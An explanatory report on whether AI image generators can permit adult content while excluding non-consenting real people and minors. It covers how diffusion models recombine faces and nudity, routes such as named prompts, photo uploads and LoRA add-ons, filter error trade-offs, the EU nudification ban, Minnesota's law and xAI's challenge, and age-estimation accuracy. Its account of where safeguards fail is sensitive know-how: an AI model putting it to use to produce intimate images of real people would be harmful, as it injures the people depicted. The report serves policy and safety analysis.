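# Can AI generators allow adult content while reliably keeping real people out of it?

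## What the generator has to tell apart

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt, or alters a photograph that a user uploads. Many generators also make video and audio. Companies differ on how much sexual material they allow. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google try to block prompts that ask for a person to appear nude or in a sexual act. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that some AI companies have begun to add "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots. A company that opens such a mode for adult content (sexually explicit or nude material meant for adults) has to allow invented adults while keeping out real people who have not consented and anyone under 18.

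People were making sexual images of others without their consent before today's generators existed. Ding and colleagues recount that Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of women celebrities with a face-swapping model in December 2017, and that X users made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with the chatbot Grok in December 2025. Such material is usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning a nude or sexual depiction of an identifiable real person who did not agree to it, whether it came from a camera or a generator. Dunn (2024), in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes*, separates three techniques for making synthetic NCII: putting a face into existing pornography, altering a photograph so that a clothed person looks nude, and generating a new image. Dunn grants that the same technology has creative and positive sexual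 uses. NCII is abusive because the person depicted did not consent.

### Four kinds of image

For a generator's maker, sexual images of people come in four kinds:

- an invented adult, who corresponds to nobody;
- a real adult who agreed to the image;
- a real adult who did not agree to it;
- anyone who is under 18 or looks it, real or invented.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, makes much the same distinction. It bans systems that make realistic intimate images of an "identifiable natural person" without that person's explicit consent, which leaves invented adults and consenting adults outside the ban. A separate clause applies to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) regardless of consent. Images of invented adults can still need a label, because the European Commission's draft guidelines on labelling, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg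 Traurig, count a realistic picture of a fictitious but natural-looking person as a deepfake.

A program that has only a picture to go on cannot tell whether the person shown exists or agreed to be shown. Suppose a generator produces a photorealistic picture of a woman of about forty, undressed, sitting by a window. The program might have composed her from random numbers, so that she resembles nobody. She might be a performer who licensed her likeness and signed an agreement for exactly this scene. Or a former partner might have uploaded a holiday photograph of her. The three files could be identical, so the program would have to classify them the same way. Consent can also differ between two pictures of the same person. The European Union's rule requires consent to "that generation or manipulation", so a performer who agreed to the window scene has not thereby agreed to the next one.

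Age is only partly like this, because a picture does carry evidence of how old someone looks. An invented figure has no date of birth, so its apparent age is the only age it has. But if a real person of seventeen looks twenty-five, the picture can't show their true age. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that national laws disagree on drawings and cartoons, although many countries already criminalise photorealistic images that reproduce a real child's likeness.

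### How a generator combines what it has learned

Creţu and colleagues describe image generation as x = M(p, z), where M is the model, p the prompt, z a set of random numbers and x the finished picture. In Stable Diffusion, a popular model of this type, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network starts from z, which amounts to visual noise, and removes the noise a little at a time, using the encoded prompt at every step. An autoencoder then converts the result into pixels. Engineers train the second network by adding noise to captioned pictures and adjusting the network until it predicts the noise they added. A new z with the same prompt gives a different picture and, if the prompt asks for a person, usually a different person.

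A user can also upload a photograph for the model to edit. The model keeps what the request doesn't change, typically the face and pose, and generates the rest. Nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed, is an edit of this kind. The body in the result is a guess based on bodies in the training data, not the person's actual body. Ding and colleagues report that the nudification app DeepNude could not produce images of men in 2019 because its training set contained only women.

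The training data need not contain the picture that the user wants. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of an avocado-shaped chair, which models could draw although their training data contained none. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained small models from scratch on four shapes in eight colours and withheld some of the 32 pairings. On pairings it had never seen, a model trained on only 11 got the shape right about 93% of the time and the colour 94.5% of the time. With three quarters of the pairings in training, both were always right. A wider variety of pairings helped more than extra pictures of the same ones.

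The models recombined familiar things fairly well, but this ability had limits. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with number of objects, shape accuracy on unseen combinations stayed near 10%, no matter how many combinations the training covered. Models also did poorly outside the range of their training. Those trained on two to seven circles drew the right number only about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine.

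Putting a particular face on a nude body seems to be an easy combination for a generator. Big image collections such as LAION-5B contain pornography, as Ding and colleagues point out, and they also contain a great many faces, so training on them shows a model nudity with many different faces and faces in many different settings. That this makes the combination easy is an inference from results on coloured shapes, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over to natural images. Work on faces gives the inference some support. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) describes a method that combines descriptions, including human facial attributes, into pictures unlike any in training. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence from a collection of celebrity faces that trained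 models already encode combinations absent from their training data, though a special procedure produced these better than an ordinary request did.

Deleting every forbidden picture from the training set does not remove a model's ability to make one. Creţu and colleagues say that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may combine the two to produce CSAM, even if its training set contained no abusive images.

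### Four routes for a real person

The simplest way to put a real person in an image is to name them in the prompt. This works for people whose captioned photographs are common in the training data, which in practice means famous people. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew millions of views on X. Dunn writes that the generator's maker had tried to prevent sexual images and images of celebrities, and that a group of users had treated getting past those measures as a contest.

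Uploaded photographs put everyone else at risk. Köver describes nudification services that require only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and provide the first few images for free. According to Ding and colleagues, a yearbook picture or a social media post is enough, and the result arrives within minutes. People can misuse general-purpose chatbots that edit pictures in the same way.

An add-on model, often called a LoRA, is a small file that teaches an existing model a new subject, such as one person's face. Creţu and colleagues say this takes three to ten pictures, which can be innocent ones from the internet. Add-ons mostly attach to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter outside the maker's control. Ding and colleagues cite a count of tens of thousands of variants of two such models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, that people built to produce non-consensual intimate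 images, mostly of women. A hosted service faces the same problem if it lets users load their own add-ons.

The last case is accidental resemblance, where nobody asks for a real person but the model produces a face close to someone's. With some eight billion people alive, this must happen often. A few of these accidents may come from diffusion models memorising pictures in their training data. Sethi and colleagues, citing earlier work, list repetition of a picture in the data as one factor in memorisation. The European Union's ban does not cover a user who makes a forbidden image by accident. Accidents are, however, the hardest case for a safeguard to detect, because it has only the finished face to inspect, whereas in the other cases it can also check the text containing a name, the uploaded photograph or the add-on file.

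### Two errors and one threshold

Many safeguards use a program that scores each request or image, say from 0 to 1, by how likely it is to be forbidden, and refuse anything that reaches a threshold the company sets. The miss rate is the share of forbidden images that get through, and the false block rate is the share of lawful images that the safeguard stops.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 10,000 of them for forbidden images. The rates below are invented for illustration.

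| Threshold | Miss rate | Forbidden images let through | False block rate | Lawful images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 3,000 | 0.2% | 1,980 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1,000 | 2% | 19,800 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 200 | 15% | 148,500 |

At 0.5, the safeguard blocks 9,000 forbidden images and 19,800 lawful ones. It wrongly blocks only 2% of lawful requests, but these are so much more common than forbidden ones that more than two thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

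Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. That requires a better score, which needs better information. In the example of the woman by the window, if pictures of invented, consenting and non-consenting adults look alike, a program that scores only the finished picture gives lawful and forbidden images the same spread of scores. The miss rate and the false block rate then add up to 100% at every threshold. A setting that stops nine in ten of the forbidden pictures, for example, also stops nine in ten of the lawful ones. In practice, pictures may carry some incidental clues, so an actual filter might do slightly better, but it would be relying on those clues rather than on whether the person is real and has consented.

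Both errors occur in practice. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in image collections, and the best found 94% of them. In a collection of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures. Removing children from the training data also left the resulting models with more trouble producing lawful images, such as a playground on request or a young woman in response to "woman" or "mother".

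Failing to block a picture of a real person is worse than wrongly blocking a fictional one, because it harms someone who had no part in the request, while a false block only deprives a user of a picture. In research that Dunn reviews, people whose pictures had been altered reported harms similar to those of people whose real intimate images had circulated, including social isolation and a continuing fear that the abuse would recur. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for blocking, but a company that sets it low enough has in effect banned adult content while still advertising it.

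### Who counts as identifiable

The line between an invented adult and a real one depends on the word "identifiable". A workable reading is that a real person is identifiable if others could recognise them in the depiction by face, body, voice, name or context. The European Union's amending regulation does not define the word. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, so official guidance is not yet final. Three cases show how unclear the word still is.

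Suppose a model who closely resembles a famous actress licenses her own face for adult images. The model is the person pictured and has agreed to it, but most viewers will think of the actress. Context is a more sensible test of whom the image is about than viewer recognition. A recognition test would deny the model the use of her own face, which is hard to defend. If the prompt names the actress or puts the figure in a costume from her best-known film, the image is about the actress. Otherwise, the model is showing herself. A program that compares only faces will treat both pictures alike.

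A generator may produce a body without a face but with a tattoo that a real woman's friends and colleagues know. Under the reading above, she is identifiable because people can recognise her. The regulation's preamble is consistent with this, since it lists face, voice or body as alternatives when it describes realism. But a face-matching system has no face to compare, and a moderator who has never met her would assume the figure was invented. The best evidence is the photograph or add-on model that supplied the tattoo. If the generator's maker kept no record of that source, the first person able to identify her may be someone who knows her.

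The last case is a poor likeness captioned with the name of the person it is meant to show. Under the preamble, a realistic depiction need not fully match the person's actual appearance, so a poor resemblance is not an automatic defence if the body looks credible. Ding and colleagues write that the crude face-swaps of the 2010s were "still extremely harmful" to the people in them, and participants in an American study cited by Dunn judged distributing sexual deepfakes highly blameworthy even when they were clearly labelled as fake. A generator's safeguards can check a name in the prompt. But if a user asks for an invented woman, downloads the picture and then types a classmate's name beneath it, the generator has already delivered a lawful image, and its safeguards cannot stop the user from turning it into an attack on a real person.

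## What the law now asks of a generator's maker

In 2026, the European Union and Minnesota passed laws that bind the makers of generators directly, but they took nearly opposite positions on how far makers are responsible for what users do. The EU's ban holds the maker of a general-purpose generator liable if its safeguards were inadequate. Minnesota's House File 1606 holds the maker liable if a user creates a prohibited image, whatever the safeguards, although a federal appeals court has put that law on hold. Most other laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) apply to the people who make or share the images and the platforms that host them.

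### What the European ban covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists forbidden practices. Regulation 2026/1744 added two, points (ba) and (bb), which have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Because audio is included, an explicit recording that uses a cloned voice can break the ban even without a picture.

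Point (bb) covers CSAM and uses the definitions in a 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children. The only exception is where national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as for police work or authorised testing of whether a system complies with the ban. Point (ba) has no such exception for testers, so a company testing its safeguards against NCII would be wise to use consenting volunteers.

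EU lawmakers explained the terms in the regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A depiction is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible, lifelike way, even in an absurd setting, such as a nude politician standing on the Moon. A depiction with a cartoonish or physically impossible body is not realistic.

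Recital 12 confirms that a company may still sell a generator of invented adults. The ban also doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. This seems to allow an edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini, even if she never agreed to it and finds it degrading. Virtual try-on and medical imaging are also allowed if they expose no intimate parts or if the person has given explicit consent.

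Under an exception in paragraph 1b, editing existing intimate material does not count as manipulation if the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives the examples of a new background, a text heading and better contrast. This spares the makers of ordinary photo software. One awkward result is that the exception seems to cover brightening a dark, leaked photograph, even if the edit makes the person easier to recognise.

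Face-swapping is a harder case, but the ban probably covers it. A literal reader of paragraph 1b could conclude otherwise, because putting a new face on an existing pornographic video exposes no more skin than the original did and leaves the sexual activity unchanged. But the person whose face the system adds wasn't in the original video, so the system has generated new intimate material of that person, and point (ba) covers generation as well as manipulation. Still, face-swapping is one of the oldest forms of this abuse, and it would have been easy to mention.

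### When a provider breaks it

EU law distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The ban applies when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, not when it develops a model capable of making intimate images. Paragraph 1a limits the ban to two situations.

One is that the system is intended to produce the forbidden material. An app that its maker sells for undressing women in photographs is an example, and adding a filter would not make it legal.

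The other concerns systems with a different purpose. A provider of such a system breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can get that output without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

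Most companies that offer adult content will find it hard to dispute foreseeability. If a model can draw nudity and edit an uploaded photograph, anyone who has followed the subject since 2017 can foresee that users will ask it to undress people. The meaning of "reproducible" is less clear. The lawmakers more plausibly meant that users can get this kind of result repeatedly than that they can regenerate an identical picture, which is possible for every picture given the same prompt and random numbers. On that reading, the term would cover a model that draws a famous actress whenever a user types her name, but not an invented face that happens to resemble a stranger's.

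"Significant technical modification" matters most for open-weight models. Someone who retrains a downloaded model on pornography has presumably modified it significantly, and the original maker can point to that. It would be odd to say the same of someone who loads a ready-made add-on model with one click on a hosted site. If a user loads one at home from downloaded files, the answer could go either way. The regulation doesn't define the term, but recital 12 lets a provider's release strategy, including open-source release, be considered when judging what corrections are reasonable after people have got around the safeguards.

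The law is unclear about generators that make sexual images of real people with their consent. Under Recital 12, the safeguards for a system intended for material "falling under this prohibition" should include a way to collect and demonstrate consent. But paragraph 1a bans a system if its intended purpose is to make that material without consent. The sensible reading is that a company may serve performers who want explicit images of themselves, but its service must include a way to collect and prove their consent.

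The rule for deployers is narrower. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, which includes getting around a generator's safeguards to make it. An advertising agency that uses a generator with weak safeguards to draw landscapes does not break the ban.

Many abusers are not deployers under the AI Act, because its definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who turns a classmate's photograph into a fake nude for his friends falls under criminal law rather than the AI Act, which covers the company that supplied the generator.

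### What "reliably prevent" means

Recital 12 sets out the test for "reliably prevent", but no article or recital gives a numerical threshold. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case" the likelihood of forbidden output. The provider must take into account known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get past the safeguards.

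The recital also lists measures a provider could use. The provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, design prompts safely and control outputs. While the service runs, it can check prompts, classify and filter content, restrict usage and detect abuse. It can also set up a notice-and-action mechanism, which lets people report an image and obliges the company to respond. None of these measures is compulsory, and using all of them would not prove compliance.

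"Sufficiently reduce" is weaker than "reliably prevent" and suggests that a single forbidden image does not put a provider in breach. The article takes precedence if the two conflict, but a court would probably read them together, since no known filter prevents everything. "Demonstrably" could be more demanding, because a company with an excellent filter has little to show an inspector if it has never measured how often the filter fails.

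The law refers to the state of the art, so the standard will change over time. Safeguards that were adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate a year later if a competitor has shown that a much better filter is affordable. But if the whole industry's safeguards are poor, matching them shouldn't be enough, because the provider must also have reduced the risk sufficiently.

One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which filters will meet the legal standard. Suppose a filter misses one forbidden request in a thousand. If each attempt is independent, a user who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting a forbidden image, and a user who makes a thousand has a 63% chance. A regulator could judge this filter by its miss rate, by the number of forbidden images it lets through in a month, or by how long a determined user needs to beat it, and each measure could lead to a different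 verdict. The Commission's guidelines may settle the matter, but they are still a draft.

There are reasonable arguments against setting a numerical pass mark. A text-only generator and a photo editor carry different risks, a fixed number would soon be out of date, and companies might tune their filters to the official test. But the uncertainty is probably harder on small companies than on large ones, which can afford lawyers and extensive testing. A common method of measurement would help even without a pass mark.

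People also disagree about how responsible a provider should be when users deliberately defeat its safeguards. A provider cannot anticipate every trick, and if it were held at fault every time one worked, it would be safe only if its generator produced no nudity at all. But providers know from cases like the Taylor Swift images that users will try, so they can be expected to plan for it.

The regulation holds a provider responsible for foreseeable circumvention unless it requires significant technical modification. Once people report a new trick, the provider has to correct it. Speed matters in practice, because a trick that nobody could have foreseen can become known misuse within days, but the regulation sets no deadline for the correction. Providers that keep control of their systems, for instance by running them on a website, can monitor and report misuse, which recital 12 mentions as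 a possible measure within the limits of data protection law. Providers that have released a model for download have no comparable way to see what users do with it.

### The lawmakers' defence, and how they passed the ban

In Recital 14, the lawmakers accept that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business, but argue that this is justified because the ban is closely tailored. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, only uses that increase nudity or explicitness, and only images made without consent. Providers whose systems have another purpose need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This flexible test makes compliance hard to predict, but it also supports the argument that the ban is proportionate. A rule that punished every failure would be clearer but harder to defend as proportionate.

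The way the ban became law is also open to criticism. Parliament and the member states added it while negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package whose declared aim is to simplify the EU's AI rules and which also postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Bundling a popular prohibition with a relaxation of other rules makes the relaxation harder to oppose and leaves less room to examine the prohibition's wording. The gap for face-swapping in paragraph 1b looks like something lawmakers might have caught in a slower process. Providers had about four months between the regulation's entry into force on 27 July and the start of the ban. In recital 11, the lawmakers justify acting now by saying that the spread of nudification apps created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition.

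### Fines and inspectors in the EU

Article 99(3) of the AI Act allows fines for forbidden practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with an annual turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000. A fine that size is a modest threat, so an order to take a small nudification app off the market may matter more.

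Who inspects a generator depends on who built it and where it runs. The Commission's AI Office alone is responsible if the same company or group of companies made both the general-purpose model and the system based on it. The Office is also responsible for systems inside very large online platforms. A small adult site that runs someone else's open-weight model would normally answer to a national authority.

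The AI Office can order a company to keep its data, give access to a system and explain how it works. It can also inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that do not cooperate. Before finding a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. A company can also offer commitments, such as a new filter or a limit on photo editing, which the AI Office can make binding instead of pursuing the case. Because the AI Office must publish its decisions, these commitments could become the first concrete examples of what an inspector considers adequate.

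### Minnesota's rule

Minnesota's lawmakers started from the harm that a single user can do. At a hearing in February 2026, three women testified that a man they had known and trusted had nudified photographs of them and dozens of others, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, added in written testimony that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is. A law that punishes only users does little for these victims. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the nudification ban, House File 1606, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

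*Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a Minnesota act that took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting a user nudify an image with it, or from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service. To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable individual did not show. The definition covers only images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

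The act takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. This list is broader than the European one, which omits the groin and inner thigh and counts breasts and buttocks only when exposed. Read literally, the Minnesota act could apply to an edit that replaces a woman's jeans with shorts. It would probably also cover many of the bikini edits that the European ban does not.

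Unlike the EU, Minnesota also defines "identifiable". A person is identifiable if anyone, including themselves, can recognise them from the image itself, or if personal information displayed with the image reveals who they are. This covers someone recognised by a tattoo or named in a caption. An invented adult who resembles nobody does not meet the definition, so the act should pose little legal risk to the maker of a generator limited to such figures.

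The text does not mention consent, so a website that undresses a performer's photograph at her own request would be in breach. It makes no exception for a provider that has good safeguards, or for one that did not know what its user was doing. The only exemption is for tools that require "technical skill". *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) describes this as substantial technological or artistic skill by a human creator who directs and controls the output. The exemption appears to protect software in which a skilled retoucher does the work by hand. It might also protect an open-weight model that is difficult to install, though someone who manages to install it can do just as much harm with it.

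A company could argue that it does not "allow" something it forbids and tries to block. The word gives a court some room to read the act narrowly, but nothing else in the text supports the argument. A final clause preserves the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. This probably would not help the company, since a generator makes the picture itself.

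The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, and for punitive damages. If a service received a million requests to undress real people and blocked 99.9% of them, the remaining thousand images would expose it to penalties of up to $500 million. Better safeguards would reduce that exposure, and a court could impose less than the maximum on a careful company. But a company with many users could bring its exposure near zero only by removing the feature. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI, the company behind Grok, told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota for fear of fines.

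This severity has some merit. The company holds nearly all the evidence, so it helps that a victim does not have to prove how a filter worked or what the state of the art was. The company also decides whether to offer photo editing at all, so it can weigh the profit against the damage. The act's weakness, which matters in court, is that it covers lawful and wanted images along with abusive ones.

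### xAI's challenge and the present state of the law

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026. It argued that the act violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it restricts images according to their content and covers too many lawful ones. The company also said that it already bans users from making nude or sexualised images of real people without consent. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports xAI's complaint that liability depends only on whether a user managed to create a forbidden image, regardless of what the company knew or intended.

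The state replies in its memorandum that the act regulates a tool. Grok's image generator produces pictures at users' request, so the state argues that xAI is not speaking when it supplies the generator. The state compares nudification technology to lock picks, whose sale is not expressive conduct even if the buyer uses them to break into a bookshop. It adds that xAI cannot claim to defend its users' freedom to make such images when it forbids them to do so and has sued some who did.

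The choice between these views determines how hard the act is to defend. If the act restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and Minnesota must normally show that no less restrictive law would achieve the same goal. If the act is content-neutral, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, and Minnesota must show that it serves a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. xAI concedes that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of real people, so the dispute is over how the act pursues that interest.

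Minnesota's claim of neutrality is open to question, because applying the act requires someone to look at a picture and see whether it shows an intimate part. The state answers that courts have accepted laws that require some inspection of content, and that the act treats a nudified politician no differently from a nudified pop star. Even under the milder test, the lack of a consent exception is hard to explain, because an exception for consenting adults would spare lawful speech and do little harm to victims. But because xAI is challenging the whole statute, it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. If nearly all nudification is abusive, the harm to a few performers may not meet that standard.

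The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August. Constantin writes that the department took no position on whether the court should suspend the act, but argued that the act goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

No court has yet ruled on the constitutional question. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the act while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. Frank found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", but called the constitutional issues complex. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Frank then refused to suspend the act during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

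On 2 October, however, the Eighth Circuit appeals court put the act on hold while the appeal proceeds, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes, so it doesn't indicate what the judges think of the act's treatment of consent or safeguards. The order may not protect other companies. The press describes the whole act as on hold, but xAI had asked for an order blocking enforcement against itself.

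### Laws on images, platforms and tools

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The removal duty applies mainly to services that provide a forum for users' content. A generator that returns images privately to the user who requested them does not appear to qualify, but one with a public gallery, or one inside a social network, has to consider the 48-hour limit for whatever its users post. Such a service needs a strong filter as well as fast removal.

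The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly share them, or who knowingly make them intending to share them. Victims could claim $150,000 in damages without proving a specific loss, and more in cases linked to offences such as stalking. A company whose generator produced the image without its knowledge would be hard to sue under the bill.

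British law goes further than either against the individual who makes an image. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create or request a realistic intimate image of another adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. This applies even if the image is never shared. The British government has also set out to use the Crime and Policing Bill to criminalise companies that supply tools designed to make NCII. A test of what a tool is designed for resembles the EU's intended-purpose trigger, and would cover a nudification app but not necessarily a general-purpose generator with poor safeguards.

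EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making or altering material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activity, and then making it accessible to the public. The offence applies only if the person did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause serious harm. Because the material must be made public, the directive does not cover a man who uses a generator to undress a neighbour in a photograph and keeps the result to himself. The AI Act's rule for deployers would not apply to him either, although a country's own criminal law might. Any EU-wide protection for the neighbour therefore has to come from the duties on whoever supplied the generator.

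| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Are good safeguards a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Providers | Supplying a system intended for NCII or CSAM | No |
| The same | Providers | Supplying a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, without adequate safeguards | Yes, if they are reasonable and adequate and the provider corrects misuse |
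| The same | Deployers | Using a system for the purpose of making such material | Not relevant, as purpose decides |
| Minnesota House File 1606 (on hold) | Owners and controllers of websites, apps and other services | Letting a user nudify an image, or doing it for the user | No, though they could reduce the number of violations and perhaps the penalty |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish NCII | Knowingly publishing it | Not relevant |
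| The same | Platforms for users' content | A valid removal request, which starts a 48-hour limit | No, the platform must remove the image |
| US DEFIANCE Act (bill) | People who make or share sexual deepfakes | Knowingly sharing them, or making them with intent to share | No specific defence, but the maker of a generator would have to have acted knowingly |
| UK creation offence | People who create or request intimate images of adults | Doing so intentionally, without consent or a reasonable belief in it | Not relevant |
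| UK measure against nudification tools | Companies that supply the tools | Supplying a tool designed to make NCII | Design decides, so safeguards matter mainly as evidence of purpose |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | People who make and publish sexual deepfakes | Publishing without consent, where serious harm is likely | Not relevant |

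## Checking that the user is an adult

A company that opens its generator to adult content has to keep children from using it. Age assurance means any method of establishing that someone is above an age limit. It checks only the user, so it does nothing to protect the people depicted from adult users. The man who nudified photographs of dozens of women he knew in Minnesota would have passed any age check. At best, a check helps the people depicted indirectly, by turning away some of the teenagers who would otherwise make fake nudes of their classmates. Judging whether a generated figure looks under 18 is a different task, although similar software can attempt it.

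### Four ways to check

Many websites ask only for a date of birth or a click on "I am over 18", a check that anyone willing to lie can pass. Stronger methods rely on a document, a face, a record of behaviour, or an organisation that already knows the user's age.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, and a liveness check tests whether the camera is pointed at a live person rather than a photograph or recording. A face-matching program compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Because the date of birth is exact, this method can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old as easily as from a 40-year-old. It fails when the software misses a forgery or the program accepts a relative who looks like the document's owner. It also shuts out adults without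 a suitable document. The user gives up a lot of privacy, since the company or its contractor receives a name, a face and often an address.

Facial age estimation needs only the selfie. Developers train a program on photographs of people whose ages they know, and the program then estimates the age of a new face, for example as 23.4. It does not identify the person, and the service can delete the picture as soon as it has the estimate. The estimate is typically wrong by two to four years, which matters little for a man of 50 but a great deal for anyone between about 14 and 25.

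A company can also infer age from behaviour, such as when someone is online and what they talk about. This is the most convenient method because the user doesn't have to do anything. But the company has to analyse everyone's activity, including that of adults who never wanted adult content. New accounts have little activity to analyse, and a teacher who spends the evening working on fractions may be mistaken for a pupil. Companies rarely publish error rates for this method.

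The last option is confirmation by a third party. The user logs in to a bank or gives a phone number, and the bank or phone operator confirms that the account holder is an adult. This confirmation is as reliable as the check that the bank or operator made when the customer signed up. It applies to the account holder, so a child on a parent's phone contract may count as an adult. The generator's maker only needs to receive a "yes", but the bank may learn that its customer was trying to enter an adult site unless an intermediary hides this.

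### How accurate facial age estimation is

The best public evidence on any of these methods is for age estimation from faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of age-estimation software on about eleven million official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 programs in its August 2025 edition. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, it ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years across the programs.

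Picture quality affects how accurately programs estimate age. The error of one program, from Jumio, rose from 3.4 years to 5.6 on webcam photos that border officers took of travellers, which are closer to what a user at home would send.

How many minors get through depends on how often a program badly overestimates a young person's age, so the average error is a poor guide, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out. The table below shows some of their results for photographs from immigration offices. "Passed at 25" means the program estimated the person's age as 25 or more.

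| Program | Average error, ages 18–24 | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Boys 14–17 passed at 25 | Girls 14–17 passed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second entry) | 2.6 years | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Regula | 2.2 years | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Incode (second entry) | 3.1 years | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Yoti (third entry) | 3.3 years | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
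| Neurotechnology (second entry) | 3.2 years | 16.9% | 2.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Hangzhou AIlu | 5.9 years | 52.2% | 26.3% | 34.1% | 36.1% |

Incode's and Neurotechnology's programs have almost the same average error, but Neurotechnology's passed three times as many 17-year-olds. The median program passed 7.8% of them. A company that buys the cheapest product could get a check that barely works, while a competitor using the same method turns away 98% of 17-year-olds.

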